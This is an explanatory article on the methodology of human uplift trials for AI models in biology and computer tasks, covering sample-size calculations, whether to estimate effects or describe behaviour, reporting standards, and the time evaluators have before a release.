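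Careful coding can change the interpretation of a trial. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the transcripts and notebooks from the 2025 laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. The original coding suggested that 56 people with models had requested the right materials for the cloning task. Only 12 of them finished it, so poor manual skill looked like the main obstacle. But many had requested several DNA fragments, of which only some were right, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right fragments and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate for the manual part was as high as 41% (12 of 29), not 21% (12 of 56).

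If better advice had led all 60 people who requested materials to the right fragments and method, and 41% of them had still succeeded, about 25 would have finished. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at the manual work. Still, it suggests that a model could have helped considerably by improving only the computer work.

### How many people a trial needs

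In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 6.6% of people without a model completed the core tasks. Suppose evaluators want to detect a model that doubles this to 13.2%. The number of people each arm needs is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the model. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of this size (its power). The calculation is then

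n = 7.85 × (0.0616 + 0.1146) / 0.00436 ≈ 317

The trial by Hong and colleagues, the largest public laboratory trial, had 77 people in one arm and 76 in the other. By the same formula, it had only about a 28% chance of detecting a doubling. The plan was reasonable when they made it, because they expected success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, and about 75 people per arm would have been enough to detect that difference.

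A trial with two arms of 317 people, each attending 39 four-hour sessions, would take almost 99,000 participant-hours. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter false-alarm limit of 0.5% for new claims, which would require about 540 people per arm. Testing whether the model helps experts more than novices would take roughly four times as many people as measuring a single effect.

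The number depends heavily on what evaluators are trying to detect:

| Success without the model | Success with the model | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | 13.2% | 317 |
| 40% | 60% | 94 |
| 6.6% | 36.6% | 26 |

A fairly small trial can therefore detect a very large increase in the success rate. But if a successful attack could kill many people, even a doubling from a low rate would matter, and small trials will usually miss it.

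Evaluators can learn more from each participant by splitting the work into segments that people attempt separately. Someone who fails the first segment still receives the materials for the second, so everyone attempts every part. The success rate on each segment will usually be higher than on the whole sequence, and evaluators can see where the model helps. However, no participant has to complete the whole process, which a real attacker would have to do.

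Computer tasks are much cheaper to study. According to the forum post *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, having engineers do 50 one-hour tasks with a new model would cost about $10,000, and perhaps ten times that with experts in a field such as cybersecurity. However, if five people do ten tasks each, one unusually good participant affects ten results, so the study provides less evidence about people in general than if 50 people did one task each.

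### Should a trial estimate an effect or describe what people do?

*Principles and Guidelines* argues that trials should estimate effects. It calls for random assignment to conditions that differ only in access to AI, and for one main outcome that researchers choose before they start. Researchers should also define their estimand, the quantity a study sets out to estimate, by specifying the people, tasks, kind of access, comparison and period.

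The effect of offering people a model differs from the effect of using it. If the offer raises success by eight percentage points but only 80% of people use the model, the effect among users is ten points, assuming the offer makes no difference to people who don't use it.

The main argument for these rules is that companies and governments use such trials to make decisions, so they need to know whether the model caused the difference. Researchers who can pick an outcome after the trial may also report whichever one looks best. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 people who run these trials. One said that studies often measure how well people use a model now, when the safety question is how well they will use it after a few years of practice. A clear estimand, meaning a definition of the exact effect the trial should measure, would prevent this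 confusion.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria take up a piece of DNA and produce a harmless protein. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with ChatGPT completed all the steps, compared with one without it. After a second attempt, the totals rose to four with ChatGPT and three without, and laboratory tests confirmed the protein for three and two of them, respectively. Experts helped participants who got stuck, so these counts provide almost no evidence of how much ChatGPT helped.

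Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that formal hypothesis tests don't make sense for uplift studies, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. They would rather record the mistakes people make at each step and how they interact with the model. In earlier sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. Recording errors like this shows where a model's help fails and where a safeguard might work, which a count of successes would not show.

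Researchers can still estimate effects when people differ, because random assignment spreads those differences across the groups and a larger sample reduces the noise they cause. A description without a comparison group can't show whether people would have made the same mistakes without the model. But the 2025 laboratory trial supports part of the case for description. Its main outcome, four successes against five, settled almost nothing, while the transcripts showed that the models often gave wrong advice, and the notebooks showed that many people had done the manual work with the wrong DNA fragments.

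The two sides also disagree less than it seems. *Principles and Guidelines* asks researchers to collect chat logs, screen recordings and interviews, and the Los Alamos pilot used random assignment.

Even a descriptive study may need many people. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest setting the size of the group with AI by dividing one by the chance that an attacker would give up after a failure. If that chance is 1%, the group should have about 100 people, so that researchers can observe successes that happen about 1% of the time. But at that success rate, a group of 100 has a 37% chance of producing no successes. Researchers would need about 300 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

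A study too small to estimate an effect can still be useful as a description, but a company should not cite the study's lack of a significant difference as evidence that a model is safe.

### What developers should disclose

Readers often can't tell what an uplift study involved. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that a model card, the report published with a model, may not reveal whether participants had a day or a week.

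*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of dangerous capabilities in chemistry and biology. Its 28 scored criteria apply only to benchmarks, but an appendix gives provisional advice on uplift studies. Under this advice, developers should explain how they designed the task and whether they consulted experts in the field. They should describe how they recruited participants, what they meant by a "novice", and what size of effect the study could have detected. They should also report the participants' AI training and experience, which models and tools the participants used, and whether safeguards were active.

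The advice also covers what developers did to stop the control group from using AI, which is hard to prevent completely. McCaslin and colleagues recommend performance bonuses because real attackers may be highly motivated, but a bonus also gives people a reason to cheat. Zhang and colleagues paid most participants in their written tasks by the hour, without bonuses, and logged every use of a model on their platform. They still could not rule out that participants used models elsewhere.

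STREAM's advice on uplift studies does not include reporting the model's score on the same task without human help, the minutes of human work or the kinds of intervention. A developer could follow all of the advice and still leave readers unable to tell whether a low result came from the model or from the people using it.

### What fits before a release

Outside evaluators may have very little time. METR had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before publishing its evaluation on 1 September (METR, 2026), and the same for Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later (METR, 2026).

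| Part of the design | Possible in ten business days? |
|---|---|
| Model alone, with or without prompts to continue | Yes |
| Second model as reviewer | Yes |
| Experts with the model on short computer tasks | Yes, if the experts and tasks are ready |
| Novices with the model on short computer tasks | Yes, with advance recruitment |
| Experts alone | Not necessary, since testers can do this earlier |
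| Eight-week laboratory trial | No |

Experts working alone don't use the new model, so testers can reuse their results for several releases. That saves money, but the comparison is no longer fully randomised, and the experts may change in the meantime. METR (2026) found that many developers no longer want to do certain tasks without AI. The forum post *cyborg evals* argues that developers who do work without AI are now slower than they used to be, and gives the example of a task that took eight hours in 2024 and now takes 20. If an engineer with AI finishes that task in four hours, the speedup is twofold against the old baseline and fivefold against the new one. The old baseline is better for measuring progress since 2024, and the new one is better for predicting what would happen if engineers lost access to AI.

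Long trials can go out of date before they finish. An eight-week trial of Mythos 5.1 that began on 1 September would have ended in late October, after the evaluation of Opus 5.5 and two weeks before the release of Mythos 5.2. A longer lead time is sometimes possible. METR (2026) had recorded its observations on Mythos 5.2 by 23 September, but that was still less than seven weeks before the release. The model can also change during a trial. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model began refusing more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available.

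A result showing that a model gives little help goes out of date faster than one showing that it helps a lot, because the next model will probably be at least as useful unless its developer adds stronger safeguards. Yet in September 2026, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* still relied on the trial of mid-2025 models for its evidence on laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and that the older models handled poorly written questions much less well.

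Romero-Severson and colleagues agree that nobody can run a laboratory trial for every release. They propose running large trials occasionally, finding the steps where a model helps or fails, and turning those steps into tests that evaluators can repeat on each new model. The questions that real novices asked would be good material, because they contain omissions and misunderstandings that expert-written benchmarks lack. Evaluators can use such tests to check whether a new model gives better advice, but they need another trial with people to find out whether novices can follow it.
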